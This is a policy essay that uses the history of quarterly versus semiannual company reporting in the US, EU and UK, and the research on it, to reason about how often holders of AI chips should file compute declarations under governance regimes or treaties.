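# How often should AI compute holders report? Evidence from quarterly and semiannual company accounts

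## What has to be decided when a reporting schedule is set

AI chips are computer chips that efficiently run the calculations needed to develop and use AI; *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives Nvidia's H100 as an example. Companies and public bodies install them by the thousand in data centers, and training or running a very capable AI system requires a great many. Several proposals for governing AI therefore start with a count of chips. The owners and operators of large stocks of chips (compute holders) would make declarations, formal statements of the chips, facilities or capacity they have or plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors work at declared chip clusters. Some governments have already written their own reporting duties.

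Whoever drafts a reporting requirement has to decide how often compute holders must report. A lot of hardware can move in a year, so monthly reports stay more current than yearly ones, but they require more paperwork and may lead to more mistakes.

Compute declarations are too new to show how often holders should report, but companies have long published accounts on yearly, half-yearly and quarterly schedules. Lawmakers have also changed how often companies must report. The US moved from half-yearly to quarterly reports in 1970, and the EU and the UK dropped compulsory quarterly reports in the 2010s. These changes are useful because a law moves a whole group of companies at once, so researchers can compare the same companies before and after. Comparing companies that chose different schedules reveals little about the effect of frequency, because those that choose to report quarterly probably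 differ in other ways from those that don't.

The US may soon change its reporting schedule again. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, published a proposal called *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Companies now file three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q, and the annual report covers the last quarter. Under the proposal, they could replace the three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. The public sent in more than 5,000 comments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026). In late November, the law firm A&O Shearman still described the option as a proposal in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

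### Interval, lag, content and checking

The question of how often compute holders should report usually includes three others, about reporting lag, content and checking. Suppose a holder counts its chips as of 31 March and delivers the figure on 15 May. The reporting interval is the time from 31 March to the date of the next count. The reporting lag is the 45 days between 31 March and 15 May. Content is what the holder must declare, such as a total or a breakdown by chip model and site. Checking is whatever an outsider does to test the figure.

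A drafter can change any of these without changing the others. If the next count after March refers to 30 September instead of 30 June, the interval doubles, but the holder still delivers the new figure 45 days after its date, on 14 November. If the holder delivers the March count on 10 April, the lag drops to ten days and the interval stays the same. Asking for chip models and sites, or sending someone to inspect the racks, changes neither the interval nor the lag.

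For the reader, interval and lag add up. Just before a new figure arrives, the latest one in hand is as old as the interval plus the lag:

- Quarterly counts with a 45-day lag: the March count is 136 days old when the June count replaces it on 14 August.
- Half-yearly counts with the same lag: it is 228 days old when the September count arrives.
- Half-yearly counts with a ten-day lag: 193 days.
- Quarterly counts with a ten-day lag: 101 days.

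Shortening the lag therefore makes the reported information 35 days fresher without adding any reports. Halving the interval makes it about 92 days fresher but doubles the number of reports.

The SEC's proposal happens to be a clean case of changing the interval alone. Companies would disclose the same things on Form 10-S as on Form 10-Q, with the same deadline after the end of the period. But US rules already provide for other half-yearly reports, with quite different settings, as the SEC describes them:

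| US report | Interval | Lag | Content | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 10-Q | 3 months | 40 or 45 days | Interim financial statements, management's discussion and other narrative items | Accountant's review |
| Form 10-S (proposed) | 6 months | 40 or 45 days | Same as Form 10-Q | Accountant's review |
| Form 1-SA, for companies making certain smaller share offerings | 6 months | 90 days | Interim financial statements and management's discussion | No review required |
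| Form 6-K, for foreign companies on the New York Stock Exchange | 6 months | Up to 6 months | Interim balance sheet and half-year income statement | No audit required |

Three of the reports in the table are half-yearly, but their lags range from 40 days to six months. Comparing the table's half-yearly reporters with its quarterly ones would capture differences in lag and checking as well as in interval. Similarly, US companies filed half-yearly between 1955 and 1970 on a form that held little more than a few lines of the income statement, so comparing that period with the present captures differences in content as much as in frequency.

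In accounting, different bodies set the rules for the content, timing and checking of reports. The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 34 Interim Financial Reporting* prescribes the minimum content of an interim report but leaves open how often and how soon companies publish one. IAS Plus' *IAS 34* explains that governments, securities regulators, stock exchanges and accountancy bodies decide those points. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for checking. In November 2026 it proposed a change that could make it easier for companies on a half-yearly schedule to raise capital, as Corso (2026) reported in *PCAOB Floats Change That Could Aid Semiannual Reporting*. A compute treaty would more likely settle everything in one text. That is convenient, but negotiators could easily bargain over the interval and forget that a long lag can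 undo much of what a short interval gains.

### Stocks, flows and events

A company's balance sheet lists stocks, which are amounts it owns or owes on one date, while its income statement lists flows, which are amounts it earned or spent over a period. A chip count is a stock because it records how many chips a holder has on one date.

When companies report every six months instead of every quarter, their earnings figures still include both quarters, but only as a combined total. Readers can recover some missing periods by subtraction. Rice Business, summarizing a comment letter on the SEC's proposal, notes that investors would have to find second-half results by subtracting the six-month figures from the full-year ones, and that this calculation invites errors.

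Unlike an earnings figure, a chip count doesn't reflect what happened between reporting dates. Suppose a holder has 10,000 chips on 31 March, receives 15,000 more in May and ships 15,000 away in August. Its half-yearly declarations for 31 March and 30 September would both accurately report 10,000 chips, whereas a count on 30 June would have shown 25,000. Studies of how often companies should report earnings may therefore understate what infrequent chip counts miss.

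Requiring holders to report chips received and disposed of, as well as chips held, can fix part of this problem without shortening the interval. Inspectors could then check that the opening count, plus chips received, minus chips disposed of, equals the closing count. In the example, the holder would have to report 15,000 chips in and 15,000 out. Inspectors could also monitor these movements directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes joint monitoring of the portals through which chips enter and leave a data center, and rates its feasibility as high, with a preparation time of under two years.

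Event notices are another way to catch changes between reporting dates. They are due when a listed event happens, rather than on a fixed calendar. US companies file them on Form 8-K, generally within four business days. The Shadow SEC (2026), a group of five law professors who comment on the SEC's work, points out that US companies have no general duty to announce important news promptly. Companies answer set questions at set times and report listed events in between. This makes it clear what is due and when, but some useful information stays inside the company until a form requires it.

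Whoever sets a reporting schedule has to decide how far event notices can stand in for periodic reports. The SEC relies on these notices in its case for the half-yearly option, noting that in 1970 companies had until ten days after the end of the month to report an event, and the list of events was much shorter. But the agency concedes that quarterly earnings news reaches Form 8-K because companies choose to publish quarterly earnings. If a company stops doing so, the notices that carry this news stop too.

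For chips, the event that triggers a report might be a delivery of 1,000 or more, or the opening of a new site. The drafter has to guess which events will matter, and a holder that splits one large delivery into ten small ones may never cross the threshold. When no report arrives, it is also hard to tell whether nothing happened or the holder failed to report. A periodic count eventually settles this, at least for chips that are still there on the counting date. Event reports and periodic counts work better together than either does alone.

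### Reviews, audits and restatements

Accountants check interim figures less thoroughly than annual ones. They review an interim report by questioning the company and looking for figures that don't fit together. The PCAOB's *AU Section 722A*, an older version of the US standard, calls these methods "inquiries and analytical procedures". The accountants can then say whether they know of any important corrections the figures need, but a review gives no basis for an opinion on whether the accounts are fairly presented. An audit is a fuller examination and ends in such an opinion.

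Reviews and audits both have rough equivalents for chips. A reviewer would compare the declared total with purchase records and electricity use and ask about anything odd. An auditor would go to the site and match serial numbers. Not every report has to be checked as thoroughly. A US company files three reviewed quarterly reports and one audited annual report each year, and a compute regulator could likewise collect frequent counts and audit only some of them.

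The draft treaty goes much further than either. Its parties would accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters, and its technical body could rerun declared computing jobs to check that the declarations were accurate. The interval between declarations matters most when inspectors have little other information, so it would matter less under the treaty, where they would already see much of what happens between declarations.

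When a published figure turns out to be wrong, the reporter has to correct it, and accountants call the correction a restatement. A holder that overlooked 1,200 chips in a storeroom on 31 March has to restate its March figure, while one that bought 1,200 chips in May just reports a higher figure in June. Restatements are useful for research because they are public and dated. However, they cover only the errors that somebody found, so stricter checking can increase their number even while the figures become more accurate.

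### Where accounts and compute declarations differ

If investors think a company's accounts give them too little information, they may sell their shares or pay less for them, which raises the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer to attract money. Rice Business reports the comment letter's argument that a company whose shareholders rely on quarterly numbers will either provide them or pay more for capital. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, SEC chair Paul Atkins lists investors' expectations and the cost of capital among the things a company might weigh when it chooses how often to report.

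The case for letting reporters choose their own frequency is much weaker for compute than for company accounts. Shareholders who are unhappy with a company's reporting can sell their shares, whereas inspectors and foreign governments have to rely on inspections, penalties and, between states, the threat to stop complying themselves. The case has weaknesses for companies too. The SEC accepts that managers' interests can diverge from shareholders', and that some of the harm from sparse reporting falls on people outside the company.

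Information asymmetry means that some people know more than others about the same thing. Research on company accounts closely examines the asymmetry between well-informed and less-informed investors. For compute, the main asymmetry is between the holder and the inspector, or between one government and another, so a finding about share trading is only indirect evidence for a treaty body.

Chips are easier to measure than earnings. To report its earnings, a company has to estimate how many customers won't pay and how long its machines will last, and revisit those estimates for each report. Chips are physical objects, so two honest people counting the chips in the same room should get the same number.

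Compute holders have to agree on what they are counting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes the chip from the accelerator (a circuit board with a chip, memory and other parts), the server that encloses several accelerators, the cluster of connected servers, and the data center that houses them. A total in servers can't be compared with a total in chips until someone states how many chips each server holds. If one company owns a chip and another operates it, the chip may be declared twice or not at all. But a drafter can settle most of this once, in the definitions. An extra chip count probably brings fewer new errors than an extra set of accounts, though this is a guess from the nature of the task, not a measured result.

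The largest difference between listed companies and compute holders may be in what they gain from reporting. Both dislike informing rivals. The Shadow SEC observes that firms often withhold facts useful to competitors, suppliers and customers even when disclosure would probably raise their share price. Requiring every firm to report eases this reluctance, since each firm then learns about the others as well. Listed firms can also raise money more cheaply when investors believe them.

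A compute holder may gain little from being believed. No lender offers it better terms because a treaty body trusts its chip count. If only a national regulator reads the declaration, it is less likely to help rivals, but the holder learns nothing about them in return. If a rival government reads it, the danger could be worse than any a company faces from its competitors. States are a partial exception, because a government that wants others to keep an agreement has a reason to make its own figures credible. Otherwise, compute holders have less reason than listed companies to avoid declaring late or understating their holdings, so a compute regime has to rely more on checking.

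A drafter who wants to use the evidence from company reporting can start with the precedents in the EU, the UK and the US, to see which setting each law changed. The next step is to look at what readers lost when reports became less frequent, whether more frequent reports contained more errors, what each extra report cost, and how companies changed their behavior to suit the schedule. The drafter can then use this evidence to judge the duties already written for AI compute, and after that put dates and numbers into a timetable.

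## How the EU, the UK and the US changed their reporting schedules

When lawmakers changed how often companies had to report, they usually also changed the content of the reports or the deadline, which makes it harder to tell what effect the reporting frequency had.

### Four changes in the US, 1946 to 1970

US companies have filed annual reports since 1935 and reports of specified events since 1936. The rules on what they file between annual reports changed four times by 1970, according to the SEC's 2026 proposal. In 1946 the agency required many companies to report their sales and operating revenue every quarter, within 45 days. In 1952 it proposed adding profit and loss statements but dropped the plan, and in 1953 it ended the quarterly reports too. For nearly two years, companies had no scheduled reports to file between annual reports.

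In 1955 the SEC introduced a half-yearly report on Form 9-K, also due within 45 days. Companies reported their sales, their profit before and after tax and a few related items, but no detailed balance sheet or commentary. Some companies didn't have to file it, including certain utilities and transport companies that already reported to other federal agencies. A compute regulator could make the same exception for a data center operator that already declares its chips to another agency, provided the two agencies share the figures.

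Between 1967 and 1969, SEC commissioner Francis Wheat led a staff review of company reporting. The SEC published the review in April 1969 as *Disclosure to Investors*, usually called the Wheat Report. Wheat's group thought investors would find a quarterly report on a fixed schedule more useful than the "irregular" Form 8-K, which companies filed only after certain listed events.

In the same SEC (1969) study, the group also rejected more demanding schedules. It considered it impracticable for companies to update all the information in a share prospectus every month, or even every quarter. It also saw no need for companies to file an event report with the SEC immediately, because stock exchanges already had policies on prompt announcements and a second filing would have burdened companies too much.

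When the SEC proposed Form 10-Q in September 1969, it intended companies to announce news promptly and then back up those announcements with detail in the quarterly form, to the same standard for every company. Combining prompt notices with regular counts also suits chip reporting.

The SEC adopted Form 10-Q in October 1970, and companies have filed three a year ever since. But the agency didn't require an outside accountant to review the figures until December 1999, 29 years later. Starting with unchecked reports would be riskier for a compute regulator, even though they are quick to set up, because compute holders gain less than listed companies do from having their figures believed.

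### The EU's interim management statements

The EU came to quarterly reporting much later. Until 2004, most member states required only annual and half-yearly reports, although six, including Italy and Spain, already had quarterly ones. According to the SEC's notice in the Federal Register (2018), supporters of more frequent reports hoped they would better protect investors, increase investor confidence, and narrow the gap in transparency between Europe and the US.

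The European Union compromised in *Directive 2004/109/EC* (2004), known as the Transparency Directive, which required listed companies to publish an interim management statement in each half of the financial year. Managers had to explain important events and transactions and describe the company's financial position and performance in general terms, but they didn't have to include accounts. Companies that already published quarterly financial reports were exempt.

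These statements contained much less than Form 10-Q, and in some ways less than the old Form 9-K:

| | Form 9-K, 1955–1970 | EU interim management statement | Form 10-Q today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | One | Two | Three |
| Period covered | Six months | From the start of the half-year to the day of publication | One quarter |
| Due | 45 days after the period ends | Between ten weeks after the half-year starts and six weeks before it ends | 40 or 45 days after the period ends |
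| Required figures | A few lines of the income statement | None | Interim financial statements with notes |
| Required text | None | Important events and a general description | Management's discussion, legal proceedings, changes in risks and other items |

Thomas Schleicher and Martin Walker, whom the SEC quoted in its Federal Register notice, observed that managers could choose which line of the accounts to comment on, if any, in the short descriptions the EU required. When the EU dropped the requirement, investors therefore stood to lose two of these descriptions a year, whereas a US company that moved from Form 10-Q to the proposed Form 10-S would publish two fewer sets of reviewed accounts. Studies of the European change probably understate what readers lose when actual figures, such as chip counts, disappear.

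The statements also had no common reference date. A company whose financial year began on 1 January could publish its first statement on any day from about 12 March to 19 May. That does little harm in a general description, but it would make a chip count unreliable. Suppose one holder declares its chips on 15 March and in April sells 5,000 of them to a second holder, which declares on 15 May. Both declarations include the same 5,000 chips. If the seller declares in May and the buyer in March, the chips appear in neither. Compute holders therefore need to count their chips on the same day, even if their reporting deadlines differ.

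### Why the EU dropped the statements

The 2004 directive required the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to report by January 2010 on whether the statements and quarterly reports gave investors what they needed. The Commission reported in May 2010. According to the Federal Register notice, it found that market participants generally thought well of the statements, but it expected that dropping them would relieve pressure on companies and encourage longer-term thinking.

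*Directive 2013/50/EU* (2013) abolished the requirement in the EU. EU lawmakers wrote that the statements and quarterly reports were a significant burden for many small and medium-sized companies and weren't necessary to protect investors. They also argued that frequent reporting encouraged short-term performance and discouraged long-term investment.

Policymakers were worried about the burden on smaller companies, but they lifted the quarterly requirement for companies of every size. A compute regulator with the same worry could exempt holders with fewer than a certain number of chips and keep a quarterly schedule for the largest holders, whose chips matter most for training very capable AI systems.

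The 2013 directive kept the half-yearly report but extended the deadline for publishing it to three months. Companies had previously had two months, according to the European Parliament's summary of the 2004 law. Lawmakers wanted to give companies more flexibility, and expected smaller companies to get more attention if reports didn't all come out at once. *Article 5 Half-yearly financial reports*, from the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, lists what the report must contain: condensed financial statements, a management report and signed-off statements from the people responsible.

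The extra month partly worked against the purpose of a half-yearly report. If a company used all the time allowed, its 31 December accounts were 243 days old when the June figures replaced them under the old deadline, and 273 days old under the new one. Companies have four months to publish their annual report, so the June figures can be 304 days old when the next one comes out on 30 April. A comparison of EU companies before and after the directive may therefore reflect the longer lag as well as the smaller number of reports.

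The European Union also stopped member states from requiring companies to publish financial information more often than every six months, unless the extra reports meet two conditions. The reports must not be a disproportionate burden, especially for smaller companies, and their content must be proportionate to what investors use to make decisions. Before requiring them, a government must also consider whether they would make companies focus too much on short-term results, or make it harder for smaller companies to list their shares. The limit doesn't apply to banks and other financial institutions, and stock exchanges can set stricter rules for the companies they list.

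This limit makes sense in a single market, where lawmakers want companies in different countries to face similar rules. A compute treaty has less reason to copy it. If one government wants monthly counts from holders on its territory, other governments lose nothing and may gain if it shares the results. A treaty could set a minimum frequency and let each party ask for more frequent reports.

### The UK leaves early

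The UK applied the EU requirement from 2007. In a 2012 review of UK share markets for the government, the economist John Kay recommended ending compulsory quarterly reporting. Ministers said in November 2013 that they supported the idea, according to IAS Plus' *We comment on the FCA consultation* (2014). The law firm CMS predicted in *Interim Management Statements to be abolished next year* (2013) that the change would come in the first half of 2014.

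The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the UK's securities markets, removed the quarterly reporting requirement on 7 November 2014, a year before the EU's deadline for doing so. Researchers can therefore compare UK companies with similar companies in other EU countries, at least some of which kept the requirement for up to a year longer.

The FCA's *Removing the Transparency Directive's requirement to publish interim management statements* (2014) reports that its consultation received only 20 responses, from nine firms, ten trade associations and one individual. Most were favorable. One critic doubted that the statements cost companies much, since managers already gather similar information for their own use. Another feared that without scheduled updates, companies would publish more unscheduled ones, such as profit warnings, which would move share prices more sharply.

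The FCA accepted that the saving wasn't always clear, but replied that the Commission had already studied the costs and that the UK now had to follow the directive. It also pointed out that companies still had to disclose, as soon as possible, information that could move their share price. A company that had held such news back for its next interim statement would have broken the rules even before the change.

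The UK's general duty to announce price-sensitive news is broader than the US system of listed events, so it gave investors some protection against a long period without news. A compute regime that dropped quarterly counts would need a similar duty to get the same protection, but the duty is harder to write for chips. Companies can use the likely effect on their share price as a rough test of which news matters, whereas the drafter of a compute rule has to choose a test, such as a change of 10% in a holder's total since its last declaration.

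Companies could still publish interim statements voluntarily, and most UK companies continued to give some kind of quarterly update. But the FCA no longer treated the statements as regulated information and declined to give guidance on how to write them. Some respondents had expected companies' practices to become less consistent as a result. The FCA agreed that this could happen, but attributed it to the EU's decision rather than its own early start.

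Other countries have also moved toward less frequent reporting. In 2018, the SEC listed Japan and Canada among the countries with quarterly requirements similar to its own. According to the SEC, Japan changed its securities law to a half-yearly schedule in 2024. Canada has more recently tried half-yearly reporting for small issuers. A compute regulator could take a similarly cautious approach by relaxing the schedule for small holders first and checking what it fails to detect as a result.

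### The US reconsiders, 2018 to 2026

In December 2018 the SEC asked the public whether some or all companies should have more choice over how often they report, and whether quarterly reporting made managers focus too much on short-term results. It also asked how to reduce duplication, since most companies announce their quarterly results in an earnings release and then file much of the same information on Form 10-Q. The SEC estimated in its Federal Register notice that an earnings release came before or alongside 63% of the Forms 10-Q filed in 2017. Among the large companies in the S&P 500, the share was 97%.

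The answers gave the SEC no clear direction. Tzachi Zach, a professor at Ohio State University, later classified 89 letters in *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting 2018 Comment Letter Tracker (S7-26-18)*. Of these, 83 took a position, and those split three ways. The SEC held a public roundtable in July 2019, but no rule followed.

The idea of half-yearly reporting returned in September 2025, when President Trump called for it and SEC chair Paul Atkins said the agency would take up the change. At the end of that month, the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small US exchange for companies that want to emphasize long-term plans, petitioned the SEC to make quarterly reports optional. The SEC published its proposal on 5 May 2026 (Juarez, 2026, *SEC Publishes Proposing Release on Semiannual Reporting*).

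The SEC would let each company choose its schedule once a year, by ticking a box on the cover of its annual report:

- A company that ticks the box files one Form 10-S, 40 or 45 days after the first half of its financial year.
- A company that leaves the box empty keeps filing three Forms 10-Q.
- No company can switch in the middle of a year.
- A company that is about to sell shares to the public for the first time makes its choice on the registration statement for the sale.

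Companies would include second-half results in the annual report without a separate breakdown, although the SEC asked for comments on whether to require one.

The SEC argues that companies would save money and management time, and that lighter reporting could persuade more of them to go or stay public. Atkins has made increasing the number of public companies a central aim. A&O Shearman cites his figures that about 4,700 companies are listed on US exchanges, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997. The SEC also thinks that the best schedule depends on the business. For example, investors in a biotechnology company with no sales may care much more about drug trials and regulators' approvals than about quarterly accounts.

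These reasons are not much help to a compute regulator, which has no interest in attracting more holders and can use a chip count for the same purpose whatever the holder's business. The cost argument does apply, though its strength depends on how much work each count takes.

The rule against switching mid-year is worth copying wherever those reporting can choose their schedule. It stops a company from dropping its quarterly report as soon as a bad quarter begins. But a company that foresees trouble a year ahead can still choose half-yearly reporting. Compute holders could exploit this gap more easily, because they order chips and build data centers well in advance. A holder that expected a large delivery in February could choose half-yearly reporting for that year, and the chips would first appear in its June count instead of a March one.

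Mixed schedules cause another problem. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that a system with more options may make the market less standardized. Suppose nine holders of AI chips in a country report quarterly and the tenth, which owns half the chips, reports every six months. The regulator can work out an up-to-date national total only twice a year, so the other nine holders' extra reports do little to improve the total.

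### Supporters and opponents

Companies have favored half-yearly reporting more than the people who read their reports have. In 2019 the stock exchange operator Nasdaq sent the SEC a survey of 183 listed companies, 75% of which thought half-yearly reports would benefit them or their investors. That year the Society for Corporate Governance asked 130 companies whether smaller and newer companies should be allowed to report half-yearly. According to the SEC, 45% said yes, 22% said no and the rest were unsure. In its 2025 petition, the Long-Term Stock Exchange wrote of "the harmful effects of mandatory quarterly reporting on long-term value creation".

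Readers of accounts mostly oppose less frequent reporting. XBRL US (2026), which promotes a standard format for financial data, cited a survey by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. Of the securities analysts who answered, 62% opposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones, and 70% opposed letting companies choose between the two. XBRL US also doubted that fewer reports would do much to encourage companies to go public.

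Opponents mainly argue that some investors would still get information between reports while others wouldn't. The SBAI, a standards body for hedge funds and similar investments, told the SEC that regular public reports give everyone equal access to information and help people spot misconduct. The Investment Adviser Association and the CFP Board, which certifies financial planners, also warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients, according to *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026). Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said small investors have no other way to learn about companies they may want to invest in.

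Fund managers were more torn. The Investment Company Institute, their US trade association, told the SEC that the proposal raised "competing policy interests".

The argument about equal access applies to compute most clearly between governments. A state with good satellites and intelligence services can estimate its rivals' data centers without declarations, while a smaller state depends on what holders declare. Less frequent reports would widen the gap between them, much as opponents of the SEC's proposal expect less frequent company reports to widen the gap between professional and small investors.

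The number of comments on the proposal is unsettled. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 5,000, while other published counts run from about 37,000 to more than 200,000. The SEC said at the end of July only that it had received "a large number" and was still posting them. It posted about 55,000 on 14 July alone, so the lower totals must be early ones or leave out form letters, which many people send with little or no change to the text. One form letter, published as the SEC's *Letter Type B*, objects that without quarterly updates investors would have too little data to value companies accurately.

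The number of letters also gives a misleading picture of informed opinion. The C. Aubrey Smith Center, an accounting research center at the University of Texas, reports in *Comment letter analyses* (2026) that the SEC had received 310 letters by 22 May and that 89% of them objected to the proposal. Among the 30 most substantive letters, only 12 (40%) objected. These numbers are small and come from early in the comment period, and any such count depends on judgment. Zach (2026) explains in *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker (S7-2026-15)* that he had to decide how to classify hedged or conditional letters.

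Better Markets complained that the SEC had printed the wrong email address for comments in the official notice, and asked it to take corrective steps. The SEC replied on its website that both addresses worked and that nobody needed to resend comments.

### Where the proposal stands

By late November 2026 the SEC hadn't adopted a final rule. Its staff were still gathering views in the autumn, and *Comments on Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (2026) lists a 29 October meeting between SEC economists and Jay Ritter, a finance professor known for his research on companies going public. On 3 November the PCAOB proposed its companion change to the rules for accountants. A&O Shearman expects final versions of some of the SEC's disclosure reforms in early 2027.

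Even if the SEC adopts the rule, many companies may keep publishing quarterly figures. Speakers at an October conference for company lawyers thought analysts might object if large, established companies stopped, according to Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026). Loan agreements could also affect the decision, and companies that often raise money may still need quarterly figures that an accountant has reviewed.

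The rule may not last either. A&O Shearman points out that the current administration is entering its final two years, and that reforms of this kind have been far from secure after recent changes of president. The SEC has reversed itself before, ending its first quarterly requirement after seven years and its half-yearly one after fifteen. Frequent changes would be especially troublesome for a compute regulator, which needs a long series of counts on matching dates to see how quickly holders are adding chips.

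## What readers lose when reports come less often

Someone who waits six months for a company's next report can still learn about the company in the meantime from press releases, competitors' accounts or their own research. How much they lose depends on how well those sources replace the information a quarterly report would have given them. Researchers can't observe what investors know, so they look for signs of it in share prices and trading.

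One common sign is the bid-ask spread, the difference between the price at which a dealer sells a share and the slightly lower price at which they will buy it. Dealers lose money when they trade with someone who knows more about the company, so they widen the spread when they suspect that some traders are much better informed than others.

### How the gap in knowledge grows between reports

Stoumbos (2023), in *The Growth of Information Asymmetry Between Earnings Announcements*, found that spreads typically grew by 3.1% between one earnings announcement and the next, then fell right after the new announcement. At that rate, a spread of 1% of the share price would widen to about 1.03%.

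The spread grew gradually through the whole period, so a report after three months stops that growth early. Some theorists expect well-informed traders to do most of their research just before an announcement. If they did, extra reports would lead to extra bursts of research and might leave ordinary investors no better off.

European companies that switched from half-yearly to quarterly reports fit this pattern. Stoumbos found that their spreads were 1.6% lower on average, with the drop coming in the second half of the old six-month gap, after the new quarterly report came out.

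These effects are small, but they come from markets where analysts and journalists follow companies all year. Fewer people watch compute holders, so outsiders' knowledge of their chips may go out of date faster, though nobody has measured this.

Chips also tend to arrive in large batches. Suppose a holder declares its chips on 31 December, receives 20,000 more in January and then nothing until July. Readers who rely on the December count will be wrong by 20,000 chips from February through June. A shorter reporting interval would correct this error sooner but wouldn't make it smaller.

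### When readers rely on other companies' news

Investors who lack a company's own figures often look at its competitors' results. For example, shares in Vodafone in the UK and NTT Docomo in Japan may rise or fall when the US phone company Verizon reports its quarterly results, according to *Salman Arif* (2020), a profile by the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management of one of the researchers who studied this habit.

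In *The Dark Side of Low Financial Reporting Frequency*, Arif and De George (2020) studied companies that report half-yearly, comparing the quarters in which they publish earnings with the quarters in which they don't. In the quarters without a report, the companies' share prices were almost twice as sensitive to results from leading US companies in the same industry.

An earlier draft, *Does financial reporting frequency affect how earnings news travels around the world?* (Arif and De George, 2015), describes the method in detail. The sample covered 2,731 earnings announcements by leading US companies from 2001 to 2012, and 20,766 shares in 31 other countries. For each US announcement, the researchers measured how the foreign shares moved over three days compared with their home market. They left out cases where another company in the same country and industry reported at about the same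 time, since investors might have been reacting to that company instead.

The share prices later moved back, which suggests that the stronger reaction was an overreaction and not just sensible use of the best news investors had. In the 2015 draft, the researchers tested buying the half-yearly companies whose shares had reacted worst to US news and selling those whose shares had reacted best. This strategy earned 0.84% over the three days around the companies' own next reports. They found no significant reversal for companies that reported every quarter.

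The difference in sensitivity was threefold in the draft but almost twofold in the published paper, so its exact size depends on how the researchers set up the test. The direction of the difference is more certain because they compared the same companies across quarters. They also looked at a group of EU companies that switched to quarterly reports around 2007. After the switch, these companies' shares reacted less to US news in the first and third quarters, when the companies had not previously reported, and about as much as before in the other two.

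Regulators could make the same mistake with chips. Suppose nine holders report quarterly and a tenth, with 100,000 chips, reports half-yearly. In March, the nine report their chip counts have grown by 30%. A regulator might assume the tenth has grown as fast and now has 130,000 chips, but its June count shows 105,000. A government that overestimated a rival's chips in this way could speed up its own purchases before the next report corrected the error.

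Bad news seems to make the problem worse. In the 2015 draft, foreign shares reacted twice as strongly to negative US news as to positive news, especially when the foreign companies weren't publishing their own figures. A government worried about a rival would see signs of more chips as bad news, so it may be most likely to overestimate a holder's chip stock when tensions are high.

### Did compulsory quarterly reports help?

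American companies reported on different schedules for two decades before quarterly reports became compulsory in 1970. Two teams used data from this period to study what happened when companies started reporting more often, and they reached different conclusions about the companies that were forced to do so.

Butler, Kraft and Weiss (2007), in *The effect of reporting frequency on the timeliness of earnings*, measured how early in the year share prices reflected a company's annual earnings. They imagined an investor who knows on the first day of the year what every company will earn that year, buys shares in those whose earnings will improve most, and bets against those whose earnings will do worst. They tracked how quickly this investor's profit would build up over the year.

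The resulting score would be 11.5 if all the profit came in the first month, which would mean prices had absorbed the earnings news almost at once. It would be 6 if the profit built up evenly, and 0.5 if it all came in the last month.

Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012), in *Financial Reporting Frequency, Information Asymmetry, and the Cost of Equity*, measured how unequally informed traders were, using the bid-ask spread and price impact, which is how far a given amount of trading moves the share price. They also estimated the cost of equity, the return that shareholders require, in several ways. To separate the effect of reporting from changes in the wider market, they matched each company that changed its reporting schedule with one of similar size in the same industry that had not, and compared the two for three years before and after the change.

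| | Butler and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample (one company in one year counts as one observation) | 28,824 observations, 1950–73 | 7,654 observations, 1951–73 |
| Main measure | How early prices reflect annual earnings | How unequally informed traders are, and the cost of equity |
| Companies that chose to report more often | Score rose from 2.29 to 5.87 | Price impact fell by 0.431 percentage points and cost of equity by 1.217 |
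| Companies that had to report more often | Score rose from 7.17 to 7.91, not statistically significant | Price impact fell by 0.455 percentage points and cost of equity by 1.279 |

In the first study, the companies that switched to more frequent reporting voluntarily had more to gain than those that had to switch. The voluntary group started with a score of 2.29, which means that their earnings news had been reaching investors late in the year. The other group started at 7.17, which means that their share prices already reflected earnings fairly early.

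The test was also too weak to rule out a benefit. Butler and colleagues had only 82 companies in the compulsory group, and the score of the similar companies used for comparison rose from 7.04 to 8.99, which was not statistically significant either. *Reporting frequency choice and capital market consequences*, which appears to be an earlier draft, has the same number of observations but describes the gains after a compulsory change as "less pronounced", a milder conclusion than no significant gain.

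The two teams also defined a compulsory change differently. Butler and colleagues included only companies that moved from half-yearly to quarterly reports in 1967 or later. Fu and colleagues also included companies that started half-yearly reports after 1954. This could matter because a second report in a year may be worth more to readers than a third and fourth.

Both findings could also be right. Well-informed traders can push a share price to about the right level before a report comes out, while everyone else still knows less. The report then does little to make the price adjust sooner, but it leaves traders more equally informed. The first study is more relevant to a regulator that wants to know about new chips sooner, and the second to governments that want to be sure their rivals don't know much more than they do.

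The cost of equity results deserve some caution. The sample average was about 8.7% by the same method, so a fall of more than one percentage point is a lot to attribute to one or two extra reports a year. Fu and colleagues did find benefits with three other statistical methods, but they didn't weigh those benefits against the costs of reporting.

A third team studied US companies that were required to report more often between 1954 and 1972. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, the companies' share prices reflected future earnings better after the change. The effect was strongest for companies with seasonal sales and those whose earnings tended not to last. Reports every few months show when in the year a company makes its money, which readers can't see from an annual total.

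The third study, *What's the Frequency?* from the McCombs School of Business, reports that companies made more voluntary disclosures when they reported more often. Some theorists had predicted that companies forced to report more often would volunteer less. The finding is mildly reassuring for a compute regulator that also relies on informal conversations with holders, though holders might not respond in the same way.

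The US data contain very little evidence on what happens when companies report less often. Fu and colleagues found 78 companies that reduced their reporting frequency, and their information asymmetry and cost of equity barely changed. But only five kept the less frequent schedule for the next three years. Investors may have expected the others to return to their old schedule, so these cases don't show what would happen if a regulator permanently moved holders from quarterly to half-yearly counts.

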